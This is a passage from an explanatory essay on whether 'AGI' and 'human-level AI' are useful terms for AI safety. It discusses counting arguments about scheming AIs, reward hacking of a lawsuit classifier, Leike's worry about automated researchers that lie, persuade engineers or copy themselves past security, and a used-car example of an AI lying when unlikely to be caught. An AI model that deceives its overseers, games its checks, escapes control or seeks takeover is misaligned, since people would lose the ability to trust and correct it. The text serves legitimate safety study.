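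Yudkowsky also distinguishes two reasons why we might fail to predict a solution. The system may search more possibilities than we can and choose one we never considered. Or we may see the solution and still not understand why it works. Someone in the 11th century with unlimited time to examine designs for cooling a house might come across a diagram of an air conditioner and dismiss it, because they would not know the relation between pressure and heat that makes it work. Yudkowsky thought some of AlphaGo's moves were like this on a small scale, and expected more such surprises outside Go, where people do not know all the rules.

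Yudkowsky thought we could still predict the outcome. If a chess program is much better than any person, an observer should expect it to play whichever move leads to a win. It no longer helps to say that the program tends to move its queen or plays badly in the centre. An observer who thinks they have found a better move is probably wrong.

Someone who knows a system's objective and level of ability can predict its success without knowing its design, which partly answers the complaint that "AGI" is too open a term. But they do need to know the objective. We can usefully predict that a chess program will win because we know it is playing to win. If we don't know an AGI's objective, we can predict only that it will get whatever it is aiming for, which is not much help to someone who wants to know whether it will hide a payment.

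The prediction also requires the system to be reliably better than us in the situations that matter. AlphaGo lost its fourth game, in which some of its moves really were bad. In a note added before publication, Yudkowsky said that this loss at least partially invalidated his reading, and that he now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". He also said that MIRI had not studied such systems in much detail, partly because their behaviour depended heavily on the implementation and he had nothing general to say about them.

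Yudkowsky's remark supports the complaint that we need to know more than a system's level of ability. The ring attack still worked against superhuman Go programs years later, so systems with both superhuman ability and exploitable flaws are more than a brief stage on the way to flawless play.

Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, viewed surprising solutions more favourably. In AI Podcast Clips' *How to Build AGI?*, he says that systems trained by playing against themselves, including AlphaZero and OpenAI's program for the video game Dota, all produced behaviour that their designers did not expect. He considers such creative solutions "an important part of AGI", as long as the surprises are useful and not random. If he is right, a term limited to solutions a person would choose would exclude much of what developers hope to gain.

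Sutskever wants only some kinds of surprise from an AI system. In the same interview he says he would be very impressed by a system that never made a mistake a person would not make, even on an ordinary task such as translation. He also thinks it is possible to build an AGI that wants people to control it, much as parents want to help their children. For example, he suggests training a component to recognise human judgments and basing a more capable system's objective on it. So he wants the system to find unexpected solutions while its aims stay predictable. Calling a system an "AGI" does not guarantee this combination, which would have to come from its training.

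### Does counting the possibilities prove anything?

A counting argument would conclude that the system is probably unsafe because only one of the 32 policies that pass the tests is safe in all five remaining situations. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a well-known counting argument about schemers, which are AIs that behave well during training so that they can gain power for their own purposes later. The argument is that many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, but only fairly specific goals would make it behave well without scheming. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

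Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning gives false predictions about ordinary neural networks. One case is a network trained on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers, and a rule that gets all 992 sums right could give any answers to the rest. The fraction of these rules that gets even half the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. Counting these rules would therefore lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on new ones, but networks learn to add pairs that were not in their training examples.

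Neural networks can represent the bad rules, but ordinary training rarely finds them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples while still getting nearly all the training examples right. These networks had less than 53% accuracy on new data, where guessing gives 50%, while a normally trained network had 98.5%. The bad networks often had weights similar to those of the good one.

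Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to assume that every possibility is equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. This assumption gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities, even though we know the same things about the system each time. In the invoice example, if all 32 policies are equally likely, the chance that the system is safe in all five untested situations is 1/32. We could instead group the policies by the number of situations in which they are safe, from zero to five. If those six groups are equally likely, the chance is 1/6. If we consider only "safe in all five" and "not safe in all five", and treat them as equally likely, it is 1/2.

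A forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, makes this point with an older puzzle, Bertrand's paradox. We draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random line across the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The question has no answer until we specify how to choose the line. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole circle.

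For a trained AI, the equivalent information is how training selects one policy over another. One response to Belrose and Pope is that counting still gives a starting point. A commenter on the forum post argues that almost no randomly chosen neural network would be both superintelligent and friendly, but that training changes the odds enormously, so nearly all the work is in understanding its effects. The post's author largely agrees that counting is some evidence, and adds that very few of the possible sets of DNA for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution has produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs. We don't know how hard it is to find a training process that favours not harming people as reliably as evolution has favoured legs.

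Another response is that the overfitting example relies on hindsight. Researchers avoid overfitting, which means memorising examples without learning the general pattern, partly because they spent years finding methods that work. Their success does not show that it was unreasonable to worry about overfitting, or that the equivalent problem with an AI's goals will be as easy to solve.

New addition problems also resemble the old ones much more closely than an order to deceive the auditors resembles an ordinary invoice. A 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows why this matters. They trained a program on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had both fitted the training, and the program had learned something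 closer to the second. But placing the coin at random in about 2% of the training levels made this much less common. Counting the goals that fitted the original training would not have predicted how easily the problem could be reduced.

Belrose and Pope think that an AI learns patterns of behaviour, and that talk of its goals is a way of describing those patterns. They object to the idea that it has a separate inner goal, which training might set to almost anything. They accept that it is an open question which learned patterns will have most influence in situations unlike the training. They imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to propose operation plans and chooses the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Even with an enormous number of proposals, they expect the system to choose a plan that exploits a flaw in the classifier,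 such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to choose a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

That is a good reason to doubt that a simple internal objective will make an AI scheme. But the plan scores well because it leaves out surgery, so the patient still doesn't get the operation. This is close to what Yudkowsky means by edge instantiation. The example is therefore more reassuring about elaborate hidden plans than about non-human solutions.

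Counting arguments depend on unsafe systems being likely, and the criticism undermines them unless they include evidence about training. The complaint about "AGI" depends only on the weaker claim that both safe and unsafe systems could meet the definition, which remains plausible even if training nearly always produces safe ones.

### Stating assumptions instead of choosing a name

Safety researchers usually make assumptions about how people will build AGI, and their conclusions depend more on those assumptions than on the term itself.

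In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed studying "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. It might come from larger neural networks and more reinforcement learning. This assumption lets researchers look for safety methods before AGI exists, because they can start with methods that apply to current techniques and ask whether those would still work as systems became more capable. It is also a reason to doubt the claim that nothing useful can be done until we know what AGI looks like.

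Christiano's assumption supports a conclusion about which problems to work on, but it does not imply that AGI will be safe. He thought that nobody would know how to make a prosaic AGI pursue the right aims, and that building one might not teach us how. His assumption looks more plausible now than it did in 2016, since today's most general systems are still neural networks that developers train by prediction and reinforcement learning. If future AGI uses a very different method, some of the research based on this assumption will probably not apply to it.

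In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler suggests instead that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task. Some services would design and train new ones, so the collection as a whole could learn to do almost anything. None would need to be an agent with long-term aims of its own.

If development goes this way, very high and broad ability does not by itself give a system a reason to avoid being shut down. A translation service, for example, has nothing left to protect once it finishes its task. People could also use some services to check the work of other services. Someone who knew only that the collection of services met a definition of AGI could not reach these conclusions about safety.

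But Drexler's assumption may not hold. Companies may want a single system that can run a long project without constant supervision, because dividing the project into bounded tasks and coordinating them takes time. Several services that pass work to each other could also behave like one agent, even if nobody designed them to. And today's language models are broader than the specialised services the assumption might suggest, although people can still use them for one limited task at a time. So the safety conclusion depends on how people use and connect the systems as well as how they build them.

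Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) combines a performance definition with several assumptions. It concentrates on systems that match or exceed 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This definition would leave the openness problem untouched, but the paper adds five assumptions about how such systems will develop:

| Assumption | What it supports |
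|---|---|
| Developers will keep using broadly the same methods for now | Safety techniques for current models are worth developing |
| AI ability will not stop at the human level | People will need help, including from AI, to supervise work they cannot judge alone |
| Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive | Researchers should favour measures that developers could put in place quickly |
| AI may speed up AI research | There may be little time to respond, so safety research may need to use AI too |
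| Ability will grow without large jumps relative to computing power and research effort | Tests on current systems can give warning about slightly stronger ones |

The table shows that an assumption can be useful even if it makes the problem harder. For example, assuming that AI may surpass people rules out a safety plan that relies on a supervisor checking every answer by hand, because that plan would work only for weaker systems.

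The last assumption, like the company's assumption about invoices of similar value, comes closest to settling what happens in untested situations. It still allows for fast progress. If AI speeds up research, ability could grow smoothly relative to effort and still change a great deal in a few months. Behaviour could also change abruptly even if ability grows smoothly. A system only slightly more capable than the last one might be the first that can reliably tell a test from real use, and its behaviour in tests would then be much weaker evidence of what it does elsewhere.

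## Does "human-level AI" mislead about what such systems can do?

"Human-level AI" seems more informative than "AGI" about what a system can do, because we all know roughly what people can do, but it is no better for predicting what the system will choose to do. The main worry about the term is that a machine that equals people on one measure may be far above or below them on others.

One argument for the term "human-level AI" is that people are the only known example of something that can learn law, run a farm and invent a vaccine. *Response to Blake Richards* discusses an interview in which Richards, a neuroscientist, calls people a "proof of concept" for an intelligence as general as they are, even though he objects to the idea of AGI. People already meet the goal of human-level intelligence, so it is possible, unlike the goals set by the most demanding definitions of AGI.

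Researchers can also test how AI systems compare with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving both the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, for each of ten mental faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. The resulting profile shows what percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty, but not how the system does the tasks.

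Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, add that policymakers and the public need the comparison with humans to judge which tasks AI could take over and what risks it poses, since they have intuitions about human ability. Romero and colleagues give little weight to Goertzel's complaint that the human level is an arbitrary point, because many useful scales rest on familiar reference points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water for temperature.

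### Which people?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human" is not a well-defined standard because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and because nobody has agreed on which tasks to count or how to combine the scores. He calls "human-level intelligence" a "sociological comparison" that cannot serve as a definition.

Suppose that on a test of 100 medical cases, the median adult diagnoses 10 correctly, the median doctor 70 and the best doctor 95. An AI system that now gets 10 right and improves by 5 cases a year already matches the median adult, and will match the median doctor in 12 years and the best doctor in 17. Two forecasters who both expect this progress could therefore disagree by 17 years about when the system becomes human-level, if one compares it with the median adult and the other with the best doctor.

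The standard is higher still if the system must match the best person in every field, since nobody is the best doctor, the best violinist and the best tax lawyer. Even "median in everything" is more demanding than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and they describe one profile that is above the median on all ten faculties. If people's abilities in these faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would have that profile. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share is larger, but it is surely less than half. A system could fall below the median on one faculty and still do as well overall as a typical person.

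Romero and colleagues want to use the whole world's population as the reference group. They give each test question a difficulty level, L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and B is a base estimated from data. Suppose 30% of university students could answer a question, but only 3% of the world's people could. With a base of 10, its level would be about 1.5, but using the students as the reference group would put it at about 0.5. Since nobody has tested the whole world, they ask a language model to estimate p from the results of narrower groups. The best versions of this method had low errors where real results were available for comparison, but that is limited support for the worldwide figures.

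For some tasks there is even less human data. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes a project that was originally meant to find out how long AI took to go from the worst human performance to the average, and from there to superhuman. This was difficult partly because some programs had played or worked only against experts.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of people. An office system might handle 95% of invoices correctly but only 60% of telephone complaints, while a competent clerk gets 85% of all work right. If invoices make up 80% of the work, the system scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88% and passes. If they make up 60%, it scores 81% and fails. Majumdar proves more generally that whether a system counts as an AGI can change when the mixture of tasks changes, even though the system stays the same. His proof uses the two most extreme mixtures, one containing only a task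 the system does well and the other only a task it does badly.

Majumdar's proof does not support his further claim that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mixture can reverse the verdict. The proof moves some of the weight to a task that the system fails, and the amount moved must exceed the failure rate that the definition allows. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks, more than 5% of the weight must move.

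"Human-level" also depends on what counts as doing the job. AI Impacts (2014), a project that researches the future of AI, imagines AI replacing every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. Under a definition that excludes such AI, machines could replace everyone without ever being human-level, but a definition that includes anything a buyer prefers would cover many existing machines.

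Writers who use "human-level AI" can meet these objections by stating which humans they are comparing the system to, on which tasks, and what counts as success. Writers who prefer "AGI" have to do the same, because Majumdar's theorem is about "AGI". Readers are perhaps more likely to miss the omission of these details with "human-level", because it sounds like a standard already.

### When the weakest ability catches up

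Even when the reference group is stated, a system's abilities are unlikely to all reach that group's level at the same time. If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, AI Impacts expects the first human-level machine to be much better than people at many skills.

To see how large the difference could be, take a system with four abilities and give a person a score of 1 on each. The system's scores double at different rates:

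| Ability | Score now | Doubles every | Reaches 1 | Score in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 2 | 3 years | 3 years ago | 8 |
| Programming | 0.5 | 1 year | Year 1 | 32 |
| Planning long projects | 0.25 | 2 years | Year 4 | 2 |
| Learning on the job | 0.25 | 3 years | Year 6 | 1 |

The system is first at least as good as people at everything in year 6, when it is 32 times as good as they are at programming and 8 times as good at recalling facts. If an ability doubles every D years, its score s years after reaching the human level of 1 is 2^(s/D). Programming reached 1 five years earlier and has doubled every year since, so its score is 2⁵ = 32.

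The average of the scores reaches 1 in just under a year, when the system is still about a third as good as a person at planning and at learning on the job. Someone who used the average would announce human-level AI about five years before someone who required the system to match a person at every ability.

"Human-level" refers to a specific moment if the abilities reach that level close together relative to how fast they grow. If all four reached 1 within the same six months and none doubled in less than a year, the strongest would be at most 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times the human level when the last one reached it. The term also works for a single ability, such as programming in year 1. But the four dates in the table span nine years. Under the strict definition, the system becomes human-level only at the last date, when its abilities are clearly unlike a person's.

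Whether the numbers are meaningful depends on the scale. A score of 32 makes sense if it measures how much working code the system writes in a day, but not if it measures the share of sentences translated correctly, since a translator who gets 95% right has little room to improve. Growth can also slow down, and a weak ability can limit what the strong ones achieve. For example, a brilliant programmer who can't plan may never finish a large project.

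A strong ability can sometimes make up for a weak one, as Deep Blue's search made up for judgment poorer than Kasparov's. This is a reason to take precautions before a system's weakest ability reaches human level. AI Impacts also warns that predictions about human-level AI may apply to a system before it technically qualifies. AI Impacts considers calling a system human-level when it is "competitive with a human", with some talents above people's and some below. It rejects this definition because a company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, even though a microscope has none of the traits that make human-level AI interesting.

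### Speed, copying and memory

One reason Byrnes gives for using "AGI" is that two workers can be equally good at every task and still differ greatly in how much they get done. In *Response to Blake Richards*, he says that anyone who uses "human-level machine intelligence" has to clarify, for instance, that the system might think a thousand times as fast as a person, or that its sense of smell might be worse than ours. He admits that none of the available terms is particularly good. Anyone who uses "AGI" also has to clarify that "general" does not mean "universal".

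Byrnes expects AI to think much faster than people. He estimates that silicon chips are 10 million times faster than the brain, so even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at running calculations in parallel, an AI could still think 100 times faster than a person and do a year of thinking in under four days. This is a rough argument about hardware, not a measurement of any system, and many projects would still have to wait for experiments, deliveries or other people.

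Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately from the ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. They note that a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Both could score the same on a test that checks only whether the booking is correct.

Copying multiplies the effect of speed. Training a person as a doctor takes many years, and the next person has to start from the beginning. Once developers have trained an AI system, they can run as many copies as their computers allow. A hundred copies that each work ten times as fast as a person would do a thousand years of one person's work every year, provided the work divides easily. Byrnes imagines copies of an AI with John von Neumann's abilities building a factory, with one hiring employees while another chooses the land.

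Copies of an AI system also share more weaknesses than members of a human team of the same size would. If a hundred copies of an accounting system all misread the same kind of invoice, they won't catch the error by checking one another's work.

People can hold only part of a complicated idea in mind at once, so they have to work through it in pieces. Byrnes thinks this makes connections harder to notice, and that an AI with the equivalent of 100 times as many brain cells could hold far more. He calls this the more speculative part of his case. A test made of short tasks could miss this difference because neither the person nor the machine would reach the limit of what it can hold in mind.

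"Human-level AI" can also overstate a system's practical effect because the term leaves out cost. An AI that equals a person but costs ten billion dollars a year to run would not replace many workers. AI Impacts therefore distinguishes "human-level at any cost" from "human-level at human cost". The second is relevant to forecasts about jobs and economic growth, while the first matters for whether an AI might obtain resources illegally, since even an expensive AI could be able to do that.

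Neither "AGI" nor "human-level AI" specifies a system's speed, memory or cost, or whether it can be copied. But "human-level" encourages readers to assume these details from what they know of people, who work at one speed, can't be duplicated and forget most of what they read.

### Does progress stop at the human level?

The word "level" can also suggest that AI progress would pause at human ability. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compared AI progress to a train that may pass Humanville Station without slowing down. Yudkowsky has argued that people exaggerate the gap in intelligence between a dull person and Einstein. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are close together, so an AI that kept improving might cross the human range quickly.

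Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes an older argument from the mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. But Good's argument starts with a machine already far above people, so it doesn't show that a merely human-level system would speed up progress much. One more researcher of ordinary ability makes little difference. A human-level system may still have a large effect, though, because people could make many copies of it and run them at high speed.

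The evidence on how fast AI crosses the human range is mixed. In a day and a half, AlphaGo Zero went from random play to beating the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Chess programs first beat an amateur in a tournament in 1967 and took another 30 years to beat the world champion. Progress might also slow near the human level in particular, because a system that learns by imitating people has fewer examples to learn from as it approaches the best of them, and people find it harder to judge its work. These obstacles need not be permanent, as AlphaGo Zero shows for a game with a clear winner. They could cause a pause, but the term "human-level AI" gives no reason to expect one.

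### OpenAI's "roughly human-level" researcher

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) set a goal of working out within four years how to align superintelligence, that is, how to get AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions. The company promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July. The plan relied on building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", running it on a very large scale, and using it to align more capable systems.

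OpenAI said that its existing methods relied on people supervising AI, and that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The first automated researcher therefore had to be good enough to do the research, but not so good that people, with help from other AI systems, could no longer check its work. "Roughly human-level" referred to this range of ability.

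A system with an uneven profile might never be both useful for alignment research and unable to deceive its supervisors. If it becomes useful in year 3 and able to deceive them in year 5, they have two years to use it with some confidence. If it can deceive them before it becomes useful, they have no such period.

In the podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Daniel Filan asked Leike, who co-led the Superalignment project, how important the "human-level" qualifier was. Leike replied that a system that knows a lot of facts "isn't particularly scary". He was concerned with how well it could lie, persuade an engineer to help it, or get past security and copy itself elsewhere. He proposed measuring those abilities and comparing them with how much the system helped with research. This is a better test than "human-level", and it doesn't require the system's overall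 ability to resemble a person's.

Leike also expected the system to have more than a human amount of influence. He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. If the automated tasks took no human time, researchers could complete 100 or 1,000 times as much work, respectively. If AI progress became very fast, he hoped that automated researchers could do thousands of years' worth of work every week. Even one thousand years of work per week would take about 52,000 people.

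Filan put to him the common criticism that an automated alignment researcher may itself be dangerous, because it has to be intelligent and creative, plan towards a goal, and understand very well how AI systems go wrong. And if people can already align such a system, it is unclear why they still need it.

Leike answered that the order in which systems gain these skills is an empirical question. He thought the researcher could do without long-term goals, because people could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and combine the results. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project. Leike replied that people could describe the wider goal in the instructions but reward each suggestion on its own, without waiting years to see whether the project succeeded. This might make the system less capable, but it would not have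 to compete with commercial products. He expected the remaining work to proceed in steps, with the first system working on aligning a slightly better successor, and so on up to superintelligence.

Leike's defence depends heavily on the claim that judging alignment research is easier than doing it. To check whether an AI assistant was helping with the judging, he suggested that researchers plant flaws in some answers, train one copy of a model to detect them, and ask another copy to write criticisms. If the first copy detected 90% of the flaws and the second mentioned only 60%, the model would apparently have information that its criticisms left out. Filan worried that training might produce criticisms that merely sound good to people. Leike agreed that this was an important concern and wanted to measure it.

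Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team before it could settle the matter. The company told Wired that other research efforts would absorb the team's work, according to Quartz. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised 20% of computing power and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Quartz reports that, according to one source, OpenAI never made clear whether it had promised 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune listed further departures that August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

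These accounts, some from unnamed sources, are evidence about OpenAI's priorities. They do not show that the strategy would have failed, because the team never built the automated researcher. As Leike said, only experiments could show whether AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes too capable for people to supervise.

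## Would human-like AI be easier to make safe?

People predict one another largely by imagining what they would do in the other person's place. A manager who finds money missing from the accounts will suspect carelessness, then perhaps theft, and knows what to ask about either. If an AI thought as people do and had similar motives, its supervisors could use the same method to guess what it would do in untested situations and to understand its mistakes. They could also expect sympathy or fear of getting caught to restrain it. Calling a system "AGI" or "human-level AI" doesn't justify these expectations, because both terms describe only what it can achieve.

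### Likeness in concepts, reasoning and motives

An AI can be human-like in one respect but not in others. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, treat intelligence and psychology as separate questions. For safety, it is useful to distinguish three kinds of likeness, because each supports a different claim:

| What is human-like | What people could then do | What could still go wrong |
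|---|---|---|
| Concepts: the system uses categories such as "lie" and "theft" as people do | Give instructions and expect the system to understand them in new cases | It knows what theft is and steals anyway |
| Reasoning: it reaches answers by steps that a person could take | Check its work and guess where it will make mistakes | It reasons like a clever embezzler |
| Motives: it wants the kinds of things that people want | Expect familiar restraints, such as sympathy and shame | It also wants power, as some people do |

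Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, uses "human-like motivations" to mean motives built from human concepts, even if no person has those motives. An AI that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible would qualify, as long as it meant by "paperclip" what we mean. An AI with human-like motivations in this sense need not feel sympathy, though the term may suggest that it would.

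Carlsmith's next essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, more directly addresses whether an AI reasons like a human. An AI might start with our concept of consent and then extend it to unfamiliar cases using arguments that no person would accept. In that case, it would be of limited use that the AI started with the same concept as us.

### Early proposals for human-like AI

Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, note that some writers reserve "AGI" for AI that engineers design from scratch and exclude AI derived from the human brain. They use the term for both, but think the two need different safety work. A brain-inspired AI would start with roughly human values, which researchers would have to protect from moral corruption and from hardware or software faults. With an engineered AI, researchers would first have to define goals that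 help people, then make sure the system kept those goals as it improved itself.

Yampolskiy and Fox thought morality, law and trade might be enough to keep early AIs cooperative if those AIs have roughly human abilities, and perhaps human-like minds. They quote the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that people need not care much what robots want if the robots get it mainly through trade. Hanson expected respect for the law to protect people even after robots became far more capable. Yampolskiy and Fox disagree, at least if the robots' minds are not human-like. A superintelligence could avoid monitoring and resist punishment, and people would have nothing to offer it in return for good behaviour. Some of these restraints therefore depend on a rough balance of power, which human-like motives alone would not preserve.

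They also write that "we do not want our machine-creations behaving in the same way humans do". For example, people value their own survival for its own sake, and a machine that did the same could be dangerous if its survival conflicted with human welfare. They would not trust a machine just because it could predict people's answers to moral questions, since it could predict those answers without acting on them.

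*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) surveys several proposals for AI that would learn human values by resembling people. Some researchers hoped that neural networks could learn moral principles too complicated to write down, because some networks had learned to classify problems much as people do. Others wanted machines to acquire virtues through habit and practice, as people are thought to.

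A more detailed proposal used LIDA, a cognitive architecture based on global workspace theory. In LIDA, small programs called codelets each detect a particular feature of the situation. One codelet might detect that a plan would break a promise, and form a coalition with others to bring this to the attention of the whole system. If the coalition won the competition for attention, the promise would influence the decision.

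Sotala and Yampolskiy named human-like architectures as one of the two most promising long-term approaches to safety, along with systems that learn human values directly. But they had serious doubts about them:

- Nobody knows how human-like a system would have to be, and a fairly small difference from people might give it values that most people would reject.
- People themselves are not reliably safe. They have often abused power, a small brain injury can change someone's behaviour greatly, and a few people even argue that humanity should become extinct.
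- A complicated, human-like mind may be hard to improve without damaging its values. In a system like LIDA, the right coalitions would have to keep winning after every change.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe how human-like behaviour could hide a difference in concepts. Suppose an AI accepts that killing someone painlessly is no crime if they would have died a microsecond later anyway and the killing does some good. A person might accept this too, since a microsecond is almost nothing. But people have no experience of beings that can redefine their own clocks. If the AI came to count a thousand years as a microsecond, the same rule would permit almost any killing. Until then, it might have answered questions about the rule as we would.

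### The same learning algorithm with different rewards

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of "brain-like AGI", thinks that researchers could copy most of what makes people intelligent without copying what makes them kind. His argument in *Response to Blake Richards* has roughly these steps:

1. Well over 90% of the human brain by volume, including the whole cortex, learns during a person's lifetime. Genes more or less fix the rest, which is mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus.
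2. That small remainder contains much of the circuitry for innate drives, such as the drives behind friendship and envy. These drives act as rewards for the learning parts.
3. A learning algorithm can pursue almost anything, depending on the reward. AlphaZero learned to win at chess, and with a different reward it would learn to play "suicide chess", a variant in which players try to lose their pieces, with superhuman skill.
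4. Researchers could therefore build a machine that learns as the cortex does but give it any reward they liked.
5. Such a machine would not have human inclinations to friendship or following norms unless its rewards were also human-like.

The proportions in step 1 are Byrnes's own estimate, but the argument does not depend on the exact figures. It assumes only that someone could separate the learning process from the drives that direct it. The argument also does not show that reward alone determines a system's motives. A commenter on the post objects that, for any reward function, one could design an agent that scores well and destroys the world. Byrnes agrees that nobody can predict an agent from its reward alone, but points out that he had specified a brain-like learning algorithm.

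"Brain-like AGI" is more specific than "AGI" about how a system learns, so researchers can study a particular kind of design before anyone builds it. Byrnes expects it to be a form of reinforcement learning in which the system learns a model of the world, uses it to plan, and learns to judge how good its plans are. But the term doesn't specify what goals the system will have. Byrnes says nobody knows which rewards, if any, would make such a system try to bring about a good future, or even reliably not try to exterminate humanity.

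### Copying human kindness

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes treats human social drives as a possible starting point for the missing rewards. He reasons that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, and that if people cannot, we are in trouble anyway. This offers limited reassurance, because people have so far had to live with others of similar power.

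He would copy only some human drives. He might keep drives such as "Sympathy Reward", which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant to think that someone we like or admire approves of us. He would leave out the drives that make us enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to provoke a fight.

Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a very capable system, because the simplest way to make everyone feel pleasure might be to strap them to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes thinks approval counteracts this in people because it leads them to take pride in being honest, following social norms and respecting what others want. But he worries that these virtues depend partly on the chance of getting caught.

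For example, suppose an AI with human-like drives sells used cars and discovers that one has a fault. It will make $600 if it tells the buyer and $900 if it hides the fault. If the buyer finds out, their disapproval is as bad for the AI as losing $1,000. When the chance of discovery is p, hiding the fault is worth

900 − 1,000p

If an AI tells the truth only when its chance of being caught lying is above 30%, it will tell the truth when the chance is 50%. If it becomes clever enough to reduce the chance to 1%, it will lie, although its drives have not changed.

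Now suppose the AI also takes pride in its honesty, so that lying is as bad for it as losing $400 even if nobody finds out. Hiding the fault is then worth at most $500, and the AI tells the truth no matter how unlikely it is to be caught. This is close to Byrnes's more optimistic view that people can care about how they would appear to Jesus or a cartoon character, who will never catch them. But pride might not be enough if the AI could make $2,000 by lying, and Byrnes is unsure whether pride lasts without some real experience of approval and disapproval. He mentions that people with unchecked power often behave badly, but that Lee Kuan Yew stayed "pretty sane and humble" through 30 years of great power in Singapore.

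An AI with these drives might also sympathise with the wrong things. People mostly ignore the welfare of bacteria, and sometimes treat other people as if their suffering did not matter. An AI could ignore people in the same way, or care so much about teddy bears that it spent resources on them instead of on people. Unlike a child, it would also not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people. Byrnes thinks the scenario he is planning for would probably end in human extinction, and he offers his approach only as a research direction.

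### Does human text produce human motives?

Today's language models learn from human writing, which might seem to make them human-like without anyone copying the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, reject this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith summarises their main argument in three premises:

1. AIs built by anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour during training.
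2. What such an AI wants most is a world that people would consider almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over the world and get what it wants most.

If all three are true, building superintelligence with these methods would be a catastrophe. In *If AIs are trained on human data...*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human data makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, but say that "this doesn't help much". They compare it to asking a million monkeys with typewriters for one act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare. They say the monkeys are far more likely to produce the one act, but will still fail.

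The comparison with random typing shows that a large improvement may not be enough, but not how far current AI is from having suitable motives. Unlike random typing, training repeatedly adjusts the system towards particular behaviour.

Another page of the supplement, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, imagines an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar as an individual, presumably without being drunk herself. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* argues more generally that predicting something well does not require a similar internal process, which is a good reason not to infer human motives from human-sounding text. A small real example is the language model that described carrying the 1 when it had added 36 and 59 by another method. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people could raise an AI like a child. In *Can't we just train it to act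 like a human?*, they write that "brains aren't blank slates", so lessons that work on children may not work on a different kind of learner. Byrnes's account of innate drives supports this point.

Experiments show that training text can change a model's behaviour in ways relevant to safety. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices in their tests from 45% to 9%, while documents about badly behaved AI increased it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The models were small by current standards, and choosing well in a test does not prove that a model has good motives. The study also does not show that more human-like models are safer, because the extra text was about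 how AI behaves.

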